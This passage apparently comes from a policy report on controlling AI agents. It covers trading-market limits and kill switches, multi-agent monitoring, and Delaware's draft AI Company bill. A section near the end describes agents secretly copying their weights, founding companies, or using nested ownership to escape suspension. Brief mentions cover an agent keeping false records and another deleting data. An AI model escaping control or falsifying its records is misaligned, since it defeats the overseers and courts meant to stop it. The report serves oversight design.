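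In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The trading also affected other investors, since the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight made up over half of the trading in them.

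Knight put trades that it could not match to a customer's order into a separate account with a $2 million limit, but had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. The account's final position, counting both purchases and sales, was more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff noticed the account growing when the market opened, but could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

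Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was less than 3% of Knight's loss, so the loss probably gave other brokers a stronger reason to check their systems.

### The American and European rules

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires the broker's controls to reject an order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total for credit or capital. They must also reject orders with an abnormal price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must have exclusive control over these financial checks, so a customer whose software trades through the broker cannot loosen them.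 The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

The rule was already in force when Knight failed, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. According to the SEC, they had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, leftover test data had cost Knight nearly $7.5 million, and it had responded with fixes for that particular fault. A company that reviews its AI agents by checking only existing controls could miss a gap in the same way.

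Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out what a trading firm must do at each stage.

| Stage | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Test the algorithm away from live systems, obtain a designated person's authorisation, and set limits on prices, order values and positions |
| When the software changes | Record what changed, when, who changed it and who approved it |
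| Before each order | Block orders with an abnormal price, value or volume, and limit the number of messages |
| During trading | Have both the trader and independent risk staff monitor activity, with alerts within five seconds |
| After a set number of repeated executions | Disable the system automatically until a designated employee re-enables it |
| In an emergency | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |

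The firm must also have a kill function. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Each year, the firm must test its systems with twice the highest message and trade volumes from the previous six months.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A trader cannot override a hard block or get around it by splitting the order. A soft block warns the trader, who can still go ahead. Like an approval gate, a soft block is open to approval fatigue, so ESMA recommends making the trader do something active to override it, such as re-entering the order's details. The briefing is not binding, but the EU regulation requires the hard blocks it describes.

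### India's registration of algorithms

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) combines order limits with registration. Its rules in *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) cover individuals who trade through software connected to a broker's API. A broker needs the exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers and approval for any later change. The exchange issues an identifier that every order from an algorithm carries, and can use it to trace the order or to stop that algorithm without shutting out the broker's other customers. People who write their own algorithms have to register them only above a set number of orders per second.

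SEBI treats the broker as the principal and the software supplier as its agent, and makes the broker responsible for customers' complaints. It sets stricter conditions for "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user cannot see or reproduce. The supplier must register as a research analyst, keep a research report on the algorithm, and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changes. A trading agent built on a language model would probably count as a black box. Repeated registration would give investigators a clear record of each version, but it would be a heavy burden for a supplier that replaces the model every few months.

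The rules were due to start on 1 August 2025, but SEBI postponed them to 1 October. Most brokers then asked for more time to change their systems. In a further circular, SEBI (2025) let brokers that were ready start in October and set a series of deadlines for the others. From 5 January 2026, brokers that had missed the deadlines could not take on new retail clients for this kind of trading. Under that timetable, the framework has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026.

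### A pre-trade check worked through

Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 10,000 shares that trade at $50. The broker's software splits the order into child orders of 1,000 shares, and a separate program checks each one against three limits:

- The price must be within 5% of the market price, so between $47.50 and $52.50.
- A single order may cover no more than 2,000 shares.
- The total exposure, meaning shares already bought plus orders still waiting, may not exceed $550,000.

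| Order | Price band | Size cap | Total exposure if sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shares at $50 | Pass | Pass | $50,000 | Sent |
| 1,000 shares at $55 | Fail | Pass | $105,000 | Blocked |
| 3,000 shares at $50 | Pass | Fail | $200,000 | Blocked |
| Nine more orders of 1,000 at $50 | Pass | Pass | $500,000 | Sent, which completes the customer's order |
| First surplus order, 1,000 at $50 | Pass | Pass | $550,000 | Sent |
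| Second surplus order, 1,000 at $50 | Pass | Pass | $600,000 | Blocked |

The surplus orders come from a fault like Knight's. Each has a normal price and size, so the first two limits would not stop them. At one order a second, the software would buy another $135 million of shares in 45 minutes, but the cumulative cap stops it after $50,000.

A closer check would compare the child orders with the parent order and block even the first surplus order. ESMA expects firms to make this comparison, because limits on each child order cannot prevent a program from looping. The SEC cites the lack of such a comparison as an example of the controls missing from SMARS.

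The cap works only if the firm measures exposure correctly. If the software sends orders faster than the exchange confirms them, a cap that counts only completed purchases will let too many orders through. Knight's position limits for its trading groups had this flaw. The EU regulation requires firms to count each order as soon as they send it. The firm also must not offset purchases of some shares against sales of others. Knight had bought $3.5 billion of some shares and sold $3.15 billion of others. The difference was only $350 million, about a twentieth of the $6.65 billion it had at risk.

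A cumulative cap can also block legitimate orders once earlier ones have used it up, as happened with the dental clinic's purchase cap. The European Commission allows a firm to submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, if risk staff verify it and a designated person authorises it. The exception must be temporary and apply to a specific trade.

### What a kill switch leaves behind

The EU's kill function cancels only orders that have not yet gone through. If Knight had used one after 45 minutes, it would still have held all its unwanted shares and owed all the shares it had sold short. It would have had to close both sets of positions, partly in stocks whose prices it had just moved.

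Stopping a program halfway through a strategy can also create risk. Suppose a program buys $1 million of one oil company's shares and is about to sell $1 million of a rival's to limit its losses if the whole industry falls. If someone stops the program between the two trades and both shares then fall 10%, the firm loses $100,000, most of which the second trade would have recovered.

Obligations to other people also continue after trading stops. Knight had sold shares without first arranging to borrow them, a step US rules require, and it still had to deliver them to the buyers. A customer with a partly filled order needs someone to complete or cancel the rest. Some firms, called market makers, have agreed with an exchange to keep offering to buy and sell. If one stops suddenly, it may break that agreement and leave other traders without a counterparty.

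The European Commission requires trading firms to have a plan for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market. The plan must cover how the firm will use the kill function and how it will manage outstanding orders and positions by other means, and the firm must test it every year. Knight Capital had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a faulty system, and they kept looking for the cause while SMARS, its order router, continued to trade. The staff should have had the authority to disconnect SMARS first and investigate afterwards.

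When someone stops an AI agent at an ordinary company, staff can take over its open commitments. This would be harder if a state official suspended a company that an agent manages, as Delaware's draft law would allow, because the company may have no employees.

### Whether the trading rules reduced failures

Two major failures happened after the rules were in place. Knight failed more than a year after the main American requirements took effect. In May 2022, more than four years after the EU's rules began to apply, share prices in several European markets suddenly plunged. FundsTech, a trade publication, attributes this to an error by a trader at Citigroup, which led some markets to suspend trading briefly. Pre-trade controls are meant to catch erroneous orders whether a person or a program causes them.

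The EU crash led ESMA (2024) and national regulators to examine how investment firms used these controls. ESMA reports that most firms had built them into their trading and risk management, but their practices often differed and were "not always robust". This is good evidence that firms adopted the controls, but it does not show whether failures became rarer or smaller. To find out, a regulator would need to compare erroneous orders relative to trading volume before and after the rules, and allow for other changes in technology.

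The firms' own records could help, since ESMA expects firms to count how often each control blocks an order. But a high count could mean either that the controls caught many dangerous orders or that the limits were too tight. India's rules are too recent for a useful comparison.

The case for cumulative caps therefore rests mainly on how they work. A working cap limits how much a faulty system can buy, provided every order has to pass through it. Knight's $2 million limit shows that setting a cap is not enough if it isn't enforced.

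### Agents that negotiate in ordinary language

Trading software can check an order because every order has a price, a quantity and a named security in standard fields. An agent that negotiates by email might write, "We can match their price on the chairs if you take the tables too, and we'll hold that until spring." This promise has no stated price or quantity, and its time limit is vague. A price band also needs a market price for comparison, which exists for timber but not for a custom-designed hotel lobby.

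The furniture maker could let its agent negotiate freely but make only a standard order form binding. Ordinary software could then check the form's price, quantity and delivery date, and add the order's value to a running total. That total should include open offers. If the agent offers five hotels $100,000 of furniture each, the company must be ready for all five to accept, even if it expects only one to.

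This would restore much of the protection that trading firms have, but because of apparent authority, the company would have to tell its counterparties that nothing outside the form binds it. The form also needs a field for unusual terms, such as exclusive rights or a long guarantee, and a person should approve anything written there. A second AI model could search the emails for promises left out of the form, though it would miss some, as Andon Labs' monitoring agents did.

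Negotiating agents also have no equivalent of an exchange. The EU's rules for trading venues, as reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, require an exchange to limit how many orders each member sends per second. The exchange must also be able to suspend a member and cancel its unexecuted orders. An agent's offers may be spread across email, chat and several suppliers' websites, where no single operator can cancel them all. A bank can block the payment, but by then the deployer may already owe the money.

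Switching off the agent does not withdraw its offers either. In common-law countries, an offer generally stays open until it expires or the other side learns of its withdrawal. The furniture maker should therefore put an early expiry date on every offer and keep a list of recipients, so that it can write to them to withdraw the offers if it has to stop the agent.

### When every agent complies and the joint result is harmful

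A cumulative cap on each agent is not enough if a company uses many agents. Ten purchasing agents that each stay within a $10,000 limit can together commit $100,000 to one failing supplier. The company can add up these commitments and cap the total, as Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker to do. Other harms that agents cause jointly are harder to measure. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper by three researchers at the bank Santander, simulates one such harm and proposes ARIA, a design for governing groups of agents in finance.

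Their simulation has 200 automated credit assessors and two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. One group has short credit histories, so the estimates of its creditworthiness are less certain. Each assessor takes its estimate and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

score = estimate − caution × uncertainty

The simulation sets uncertainty at 0.30 for applicants with long histories and 0.65 for those with short ones, and caution starts at about 0.3. If two applicants both have an estimate of 0.5, the one with a long history scores 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.41, and the one with a short history scores 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.305. With a pass mark of 0.35, for example, the assessor approves only the first. The assessor still passes its own fairness check, because the check tests only whether it treats equal scores equally.

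The assessors share information about losses and become more cautious over time. The gap between the two groups' approval rates grows from 5 to 41 percentage points, although no assessor fails its check. In a second version, a monitor measures the gap across all assessors. When the gap exceeds 5 points, the system reduces the authority of a tenth of them and applies a correction to the rest of the process. This keeps the gap at about 5.2 points.

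ARIA also includes an earlier warning, which compares the mix of decisions that the agents make with the mix that the company expected:

M₂ = 1 − D/log 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. M₂ is 1 when the distributions match and 0 when they do not overlap. If a company expects its agents to approve half of all requests and they approve every one, M₂ is about 0.69. In a second simulation, M₂ triggered an alarm a median of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only forbidden actions. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues designed the drift so that harmless decisions changed first, which favours M₂, and they caution against reading the result as a general advantage.

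When a monitor triggers an alert under ARIA, the company first watches the agents more closely, then reduces their authority, then isolates them from live systems, and shuts them down only if necessary. This staged response could avoid some of the damage a sudden stop causes, but it would be too slow for a fault like Knight's, which needs an automatic hard limit.

The simulations show that checking agents one at a time can miss a serious joint harm, but they provide little evidence of how well ARIA would work in a bank. The simulated assessors are simple formulas, not language models, and the monitor measures the gap directly, whereas a real bank would have delays and incomplete data. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues present ARIA as a research proposal and plan to measure its business costs in field trials.

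Even a successful trial would cover only one institution's agents. If agents at several companies rely on the same price forecast and place large orders with the same supplier, each company's monitor may find nothing wrong. A stock exchange operator has a record of every order on its market and can detect such a pattern. To detect it, companies whose agents negotiate by email would have to share their records with one another or with a regulator, but sharing prices among competitors can break competition law.

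## Delaware's draft AI company: registration, records and suspension

The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill of 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new kind of company managed by an AI agent, called an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AIC would be a legal person with exactly one owner, called the member. A member could form an AIC only to take part in a supervised test programme (a regulatory sandbox), which can exempt participants from some state rules. Chapter 80 of the draft (§§ 8001 to 8013) sets up the programme, and Chapter 81 (§§ 81-101 to 81-904) sets out the law governing AICs.

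American law generally treats software as an instrument of the person who uses it, but § 81-301 of the draft would make the managing software "an agent of the AIC". Its dealings would bind the AIC much as a human manager's dealings bind an ordinary company.

### Origin and current status

The project began with House Joint Resolution 7, which directed the state's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State to design a sandbox. According to the tracking service BillTrack50 (2025), the resolution was introduced on 25 June 2025 and the governor signed it on 23 July. The Delaware Department of State acknowledged in *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025) that the sandbox would still need legislation.

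The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that it had formed a subcommittee under Patrick Callahan and that the Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, had set up a separate group to study possible structures. Patibanda-Sanchez had told the commission that an AI agent probably could not form an ordinary limited liability company (LLC), because Delaware's procedures involve people at several points. She asked whether the state should allow agents to do so and, according to GovTech, said her office had "way more questions than any kind of answer".

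The bill's principal drafter is John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger, according to the local news outlet Spotlight Delaware. Norm Ai, a company that encodes law and regulation into AI systems, leads a public-private partnership on how businesses will take part. Its founder, John Nay, and the Secretary of State made the case for the AIC in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). They argue that agents will do business whatever the law says, and that a company provides a definite party to hold responsible and to recover damages from. If agents have no lawful way to operate, they expect the activity to move offshore and onto anonymous networks.

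Delaware also has a financial interest. Taxes and fees from companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit". Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that the official who would run the programme wrote the plan with the founder of the firm building it. The Department of State declined to say whether it pays Norm Ai or what written agreements the two have, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*.

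Quinn (2026) reported on 19 November 2026, in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, that nobody had yet introduced the bill. Legislators expect to consider it in January 2027, and it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax. A congressional oversight committee has questioned the state's work on AICs (Delaware Public Media, *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2026).

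### From application to first customer

Suppose a Delaware LLC owns 30 forklifts that stand idle for part of the year and wants an agent to run a business renting them to warehouses. The LLC can apply because it is an entity organised under Delaware law (§ 8005(b)). Chapter 81 would also let an individual own an AIC, but Chapter 80 admits only entities to the programme, so no individual could own one during the test.

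In its application, the LLC describes the business, its benefits, the testing plan, and the risks to customers and the public. It lists every state law or licensing rule from which it wants an exemption, and proves that it and the AIC would have enough capital. It also explains how it would wind the business down if the test ran its full term or if the LLC or the state stopped it early. In case the state stops the test, the LLC has to describe the emergency measures that would promptly halt the agent.

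The LLC must also swear that it has "the technical and operational ability to terminate" the agent (§ 8005(c)(10)), but the draft does not require it to demonstrate this. An applicant could swear this in good faith without ever having tried to stop the agent while rentals were in progress. EU trading firms, by contrast, must test their shutdown plans every year. The committee that approves applications may attach conditions (§ 8006(d)(5)), so it could require a test shutdown.

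The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary designates, acts as Sandbox Administrator. The Administrator has ten business days to check the application, consult the affected agencies, and make a recommendation. Any agency can veto an exemption from its own rules. A Sandbox Committee then decides within 30 days of the filing, though it can extend the deadline. Four of its ten voting members are the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, and the chair of the AI Commission. The governor appoints two lawyers and two people with AI experience, and the Secretary appoints the other two members. This timetable leaves little time for technical testing, and the draft guarantees only two seats to people with AI experience.

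Once the committee approves the application, the LLC forms the AIC by filing a certificate, and the Administrator issues a registration number. The company's name must contain "AIC" or the full phrase, so anyone it writes to can tell what kind of company it is. The AIC also needs a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers on its behalf. The registered agent must serve more than 50 companies that are not AICs and keep a Delaware office with a person present during business hours (§ 81-109). It also holds contact details for an individual who represents the member. A claimant can therefore start a lawsuit without finding out who set up the software.

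Before dealing with a warehouse, the AIC must give it the following information (§ 8008):

- The LLC's name, contact details and registration number
- The fact that Delaware has authorised the test but does not endorse it
- The protection from liability that the LLC and the AIC enjoy
- The date on which the test should end, with a warning that it may end sooner
- Where to complain
- The rule that any dispute over the transaction goes to Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialist business court

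The last item favours the AIC. A small warehouse in Ohio with a $3,000 complaint would have to pursue it in Delaware, and may decide it isn't worth the cost.

The draft allows AICs to test their business only with counterparties (§ 8007(b)), which it defines as entities, not individuals (§ 8001). The forklift company therefore could not rent to a self-employed builder who has no company, and Andon Market could not operate as an AIC because it sells to walk-in customers. An AIC could still harm individuals it does not deal with directly. If the agent rents out a forklift with faulty brakes, the injured person will probably be a warehouse worker who never received any of the disclosures. The draft leaves open whether an AIC may hire individuals.

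### How long the test lasts

Each AIC's test may last up to 24 months from the day the AIC receives its number (§ 8007). The programme closes 30 months after it starts (§ 8003), and the Act expires 36 months after it becomes law unless the legislature extends it.

If the bill became law on 1 July 2027 and the state took the full six months allowed to start the programme, the programme would run from 1 January 2028 to 1 July 2030, when the Act would also expire. A company that received its number after 1 July 2028 would have less than 24 months before the programme ended.

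The time limit might not leave legislators with a full record for deciding what to do next, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say it will. The committee has up to six months after the last test ends to publish its final report (§ 8013), so the report could arrive after the Act has expired. The committee may publish interim reports but doesn't have to, and without them legislators could have to vote on an extension with little public evidence.

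### The record of every action

Under § 81-301(c), the managing agent "must document any action" it takes in a signed record, with no exception for small actions. Chapter 80 defines records to include everything an agent receives as input or creates as output, which would cover a warehouse's emails to the agent as well as its replies.

Signing a record under the draft only requires attaching an electronic symbol, sound or process with the intention of authenticating it, so a typed name could qualify. Hash chains and outside copies, which would expose later changes, are optional. The draft also makes the agent responsible for keeping the record. An AIC that relied on its agent's own account could therefore comply with § 81-301 and still have a record as false as the notes kept by Claudius, Anthropic's shop agent. The forklift LLC could avoid this by having the booking and payment software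 write the entries.

The member must keep the records for at least two years after its participation ends (§ 8010), so an entry from the first day of a 24-month test would have to be kept for at least four years. But if an AIC dissolves and publishes a notice inviting claims, people it did not contact directly have three years from publication to sue (§ 81-604). By the third year, the member could have lawfully deleted the log. The retention period may also outlast the Act. A member whose test ended in January 2030 would have to keep its records until January 2032, but the Act expires in July 2030 and the draft has no clause to keep the duty in force after that.

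### What the agent knows and intends

Fraud and many other wrongs depend on what the defendant knew or intended, and those terms are hard to apply to software. The draft would therefore presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent possesses, retains, or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training" (§ 81-103). It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably foresee.

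Suppose a manufacturer emails the AIC to warn that the brakes on one type of forklift can fail. The agent files the email and tells the next customer that the forklift is safe. An injured worker would not have to prove that the AI model had processed the warning, because the agent possessed the email. The AIC would have to rebut the presumption, and the draft gives no guidance on what evidence would be enough.

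The phrase "can derive" covers much more, because large language models are trained on a large share of the world's public text. An AIC about to sign an onion contract like the one in Anthropic's shop would probably count as knowing the law against it. This would encourage the member to have software check contracts before the agent signs them, but it could also hold an AIC to a standard of knowledge no human manager could meet.

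The presumptions would only partly solve the problem with hacking law that Paul Ohm described to the Senate. Delaware can decide what counts as intent under its own statutes, but not under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the draft does not specify whether the presumptions apply in criminal cases.

### The stated purpose as an action limit

Every AIC must file a "reasonably detailed" statement of its purpose, and it has power to act only within that purpose (§ 81-204). Any lawful purpose is allowed except banking. The forklift company might state that it rents forklifts to warehouse businesses for up to six months. If its agent bought $40,000 of laptops to resell, the purchase would be outside that purpose.

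This limit may defeat a claim of apparent authority, unlike one that exists only in a deployer's settings. Under § 81-103(d), everyone except the member counts as knowing what is in an AIC's public filings. The laptop seller would therefore find it hard to argue that it reasonably thought the agent was allowed to buy laptops. The rule protects the AIC to the seller's disadvantage, and few sellers will look up a company's purpose before accepting an order.

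The draft does not settle whether the laptop contract is void. Company law once had a similar rule, called *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"), but American legislatures largely abandoned it because it let companies get out of contracts that had turned out badly. The draft is clearer about the consequences for the AIC and its member. The state can suspend the business or a court can dissolve it, and the member can lose its liability protection if it knew or should have known what the agent was doing.

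A purpose written in ordinary language is also hard to enforce with software. A program can block an order above $2,000, but a person or another model has to judge whether buying a trailer to deliver forklifts is part of renting them out. A purpose can also allow far too much, since the agent could rent out all 30 forklifts at $1 a day and stay within it. The draft sets no spending cap or approval gates, so the committee would have to impose them as conditions of approval. The member can amend the purpose at any time by filing a new certificate, although the new business would still have to match the application the committee approved.

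### Three ways to stop an AIC

The member, the Sandbox Administrator and the Court of Chancery can each stop an AIC, on different grounds.

| | Member | Sandbox Administrator | Court of Chancery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | §§ 8009(d) and 81-601(a)(2) | § 8009(e) | § 81-601(a)(4) |
| Who can start the process | The member | The Administrator | A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General |
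| Grounds | None needed | Reasonable grounds to believe that the participant has broken, is breaking or is about to break the rules | Cause, such as too little capital, unlawful activity, acting outside the purpose, or 30 days without an agent |
| Result | Leaving the programme or dissolving the AIC | Immediate suspension or revocation, and an order to dissolve | Dissolution or another remedy |
| Appeal | None needed | To the Sandbox Committee, whose decision is final | To the Delaware Supreme Court, as in other Chancery cases |

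The member's power is the quickest, because the member can switch off the agent without asking anyone. A member that does this without closing the business must run the AIC itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days (§ 81-301(d)). This partly solves the problem of a company with no employees, since someone outside the AIC has a duty to step in. But a member that is an LLC with no staff may be unable to fulfil that duty, so the committee would need to check this before approving the application.

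The Administrator can act before any harm occurs, without a court's permission. The grounds include crimes, deceptive trade practices, and activity outside the AIC's purpose or the approved application. They also include anything "contrary to public policy" or harmful to the state or its residents, which gives the Administrator very wide discretion. The Committee can also suspend a participant, and it must write further rules on suspension.

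The court is the only route a private party can use. A warehouse that is owed money by the AIC is a creditor and can ask the court to dissolve the AIC. An injured worker might first have to win a judgment to count as a creditor.

None of these routes is automatic, so none would be fast enough to prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS. Even an Administrator who can act "immediately" must first learn that something is wrong. The draft requires members to report adverse events promptly but leaves the definition of an adverse event to later rules.

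Stopping the AIC does not cancel its obligations. If the Administrator revokes the forklift company's authorisation while 12 warehouses have forklifts on six-month rentals, the wind-down plan has to explain how the LLC will honour those rentals or transfer them to another firm (§ 8005(c)(6)). During the winding up, the AIC collects its assets and pays its debts. It may keep trading for a reasonable time if that preserves the assets' value. If it writes to people with known claims, it must give them at least 120 days to respond.

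The draft deals poorly with a member that fails. If the LLC goes bankrupt, it automatically stops being the member (§ 81-401(c)). An AIC without a member dissolves, and a representative of the former member "may" wind it up, but nobody has to (§ 81-602(a)). The agent could go on renting out forklifts for a company that has legally ceased to trade, until a creditor or an official persuades the court to appoint a receiver to take control of the company's affairs.

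### Secret records and no judicial review

The public could look up an AIC's certificate, which gives its name, purpose, member and registered agent. Almost everything that would show how well the agent behaves would be confidential. Under § 8011, records that a participant submits to the state would be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. State agencies, federal and foreign regulators, auditors and grand juries could see them, but journalists, customers and researchers could not. When the state passes a complaint or the results of an investigation to another agency, § 8011(d) would forbid the participant to disclose that information to the public unless a law requires it.

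Some of this confidentiality is justified. Applicants have to describe their systems and the systems' weaknesses, and they would be less frank if competitors could read the answers. Hadfield would also keep developers' technical disclosures confidential in her proposed register of advanced AI models, because she wants the government to understand the technology and treats public transparency as a separate goal. But Delaware could publish a list of suspended AICs and a count of adverse events without revealing trade secrets, prompts or business plans.

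The secrecy also makes the registration number hard to check. A certificate of formation may contain only the items on a fixed list, and the number isn't among them (§ 81-201). The draft does not require the state to publish the numbers or mark which ones it has suspended. A warehouse that receives a number can confirm from the public record that the AIC exists, but it would have to ask the Administrator whether the number is still valid, and the Administrator has no duty to answer.

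Courts would have almost no role in checking the programme's officials. The Committee's decisions to admit, reject or suspend a company would not be open to judicial review under the state's Administrative Procedures Act "or otherwise appealable" (§§ 8006(h) and 8009(e)(3)). The argument for this rule is that a regulator may need to stop an agent within hours, and that companies join voluntarily, for a limited time, knowing the terms. These reasons justify letting a suspension take effect at once, but they do not explain why a court could not review the decision a month later.

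The arrangement would also concentrate power in one office. The Secretary of State would run the programme as Administrator, chair the Committee that hears appeals against the Administrator, and appoint two of its other members. The Chief Justice, who leads the court that hears appeals from the Court of Chancery, would also sit on the Committee and so might have to step aside from some AIC cases. The ban on appeals also disadvantages the public, because a rival firm or a consumer group could not ask a court to review the Committee's decision to admit a dangerous applicant.

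Christopher Bruner, who teaches business law at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that Delaware has "no overarching regulatory plan" for the consequences of AI-run companies. This is somewhat harsh, because the draft has detailed rules on disclosure, suspension and winding up. But it leaves the rules on the amount of capital, the reporting of adverse events and further details of suspension to officials, who have not yet written them.

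### Registering the company or the agent

Delaware would register the company, but only private documents would identify the agent. The AIC's operating agreement, an internal contract that it does not file with the state, must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training. The member can change all three without amending the agreement, provided the summary stays accurate (§ 81-205(c)). The forklift company's member could therefore replace its model without any change to the public record. If the change took the business outside the approved application, the Administrator could suspend it, but only after learning of the change. India's rules for "black box" trading algorithms, by contrast, require a new registration after each such change.

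Company registration helps people who sue, because they need a defendant with an address and assets and rarely care which model it runs. It is less useful for preventing the same harm from happening again. If a model has a dangerous fault, the state would want to find every AIC that uses it, and Delaware's public register could not show which ones do.

Several legal scholars propose registering the agent itself. Hadfield argues that agents in commerce need public, durable and traceable identification. If the law held users or developers liable, each agent's entry would name the person or business responsible for it. The entry would also list the agent's own assets if the law made agents legal persons. In either case, counterparties would have to check that the registration was valid, as business customers would in her scheme for AI models, so revoking it would quickly remove most of the agent's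 economic value. Delaware's draft requires the AIC to disclose a number but does not require counterparties to check it.

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three levels of registration, so that the burden rises with the risk:

- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration records defined attributes and gives legal protections in return, to encourage people to register voluntarily.
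- Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is a third party's promise to pay if the agent's owner does not, and a contract for resolving disputes that both people and software can read.

Werbach would keep the register on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. An AIC resembles his upper levels, since its member accepts supervision and capital rules in exchange for limited liability. The lowest level would cover the far larger number of agents that ordinary companies use, which Delaware's draft does not cover.

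*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains why the member's supervision may not be enough. The law of agency deals with people who know more than their principals, have discretion, and may be disloyal. Principals usually respond with incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt doubts that these will work on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret, and calls for new infrastructure to make agents visible and to assign liability. The forklift LLC would face this difficulty if its agent wrote thousands of signed records a day. A register could help the state connect similar failures at different companies, though it would not help the LLC read its own records.

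Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), draws on the rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars. She argues that legal personhood alone provides no representative, no assets and no way to stop the activity. She proposes combining registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's life, and suspension. The AIC is more than bare personhood by this standard, because it has a member, capital and a suspension procedure. It is weakest on traceability, since the agent can change without any public record.

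The two kinds of registration are compatible. Delaware could add a model and version field to each AIC's entry and require an update within a few days of any change. Members would object to the paperwork, as India's software suppliers might, but a notice takes far less effort than a new approval.

### Copies that escape a suspension

Suspension works only if the suspended agent stops acting. An agent that expected a sanction might copy itself to a computer outside the member's control. The Administrator could then dissolve the AIC while the copy kept operating under another name. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* that unregistered agents able to replicate themselves could contribute to broad economic instability if governments do not act quickly enough.

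*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a case in which an agent built on a future Claude model secretly copies its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The paper accepts that the agent can do this, but argues that the copy is dangerous only when someone or something runs it, which takes computing power. It proposes that agents hold their resources through registered companies, which it calls A-corps. A new copy would have no company or money of its own, so the original would have to give it a share of what the A-corp owns. As CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) explains, the law can confiscate assets inside a registered company, but it has no such power over "an anonymous swarm of copies".

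This gives an honest business good reason to keep its agent inside a company, and an agent good reason to hesitate before sharing its budget with a copy. It gives less reason to a copy that steals computing power or earns money from customers who do not ask who they are dealing with. Blycha and colleagues also say that models may soon be able to replicate without access to a data centre, citing research that Anthropic published in October 2026. If so, control over large computing providers would restrain copies less than the A-corp argument assumes.

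An escaped agent might also try to found a new company. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a hypothetical program, Orphan AI, that a company built to find gaps between existing patents. Orphan AI sets up its own company, transfers patents to it and starts selling medical software. Delaware's draft would make it hard to do this with an AIC. The Committee has to approve each one, the member must sign the certificate under penalty of perjury, and no AIC may own another (§ 81-201(a)). An AIC might get around the last rule by owning an ordinary LLC, which the draft does not stop, and having that LLC become the member of another AIC. To catch this, the Committee would have to ask who owns each applicant.

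These scenarios are hypothetical, and since no AIC exists, nobody has tested whether an agent would evade a suspension. A human owner could evade one much more easily. If the Administrator revoked the forklift company's authorisation, the LLC's owners could install the same agent in an ordinary company the next day, without joining the programme. They would lose the AIC's special protections but keep an LLC's limited liability. They could also apply again through a new LLC. The application covers past sanctions against the applicant and its key personnel (§ 8005(c)(3)), but not sanctions involving the agent, so a new LLC with different staff could truthfully report none.

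Registering the agent would make that kind of evasion easier to detect, as long as a small change to its instructions did not legally make it a new agent. Registration would do nothing about unregistered copies. Blycha and colleagues would have organisations admit only registered agents to their systems, and Hadfield's duty to verify would have a similar effect on trade. Both proposals depend on a register that counterparties can check when they transact, which Delaware's draft does not provide.

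## Delaware's draft AI company: minimum capital and the owner's liability

Suspending an AIC can prevent further harm, but it does not compensate anyone the company has already harmed. A claimant can usually collect only what the AIC owns, so the Delaware General Assembly's draft requires the member to contribute and maintain a minimum amount of capital. The draft does not set that amount, and it is unclear whether the member must add money after an accident the company cannot pay for.

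### The judgment-proof problem

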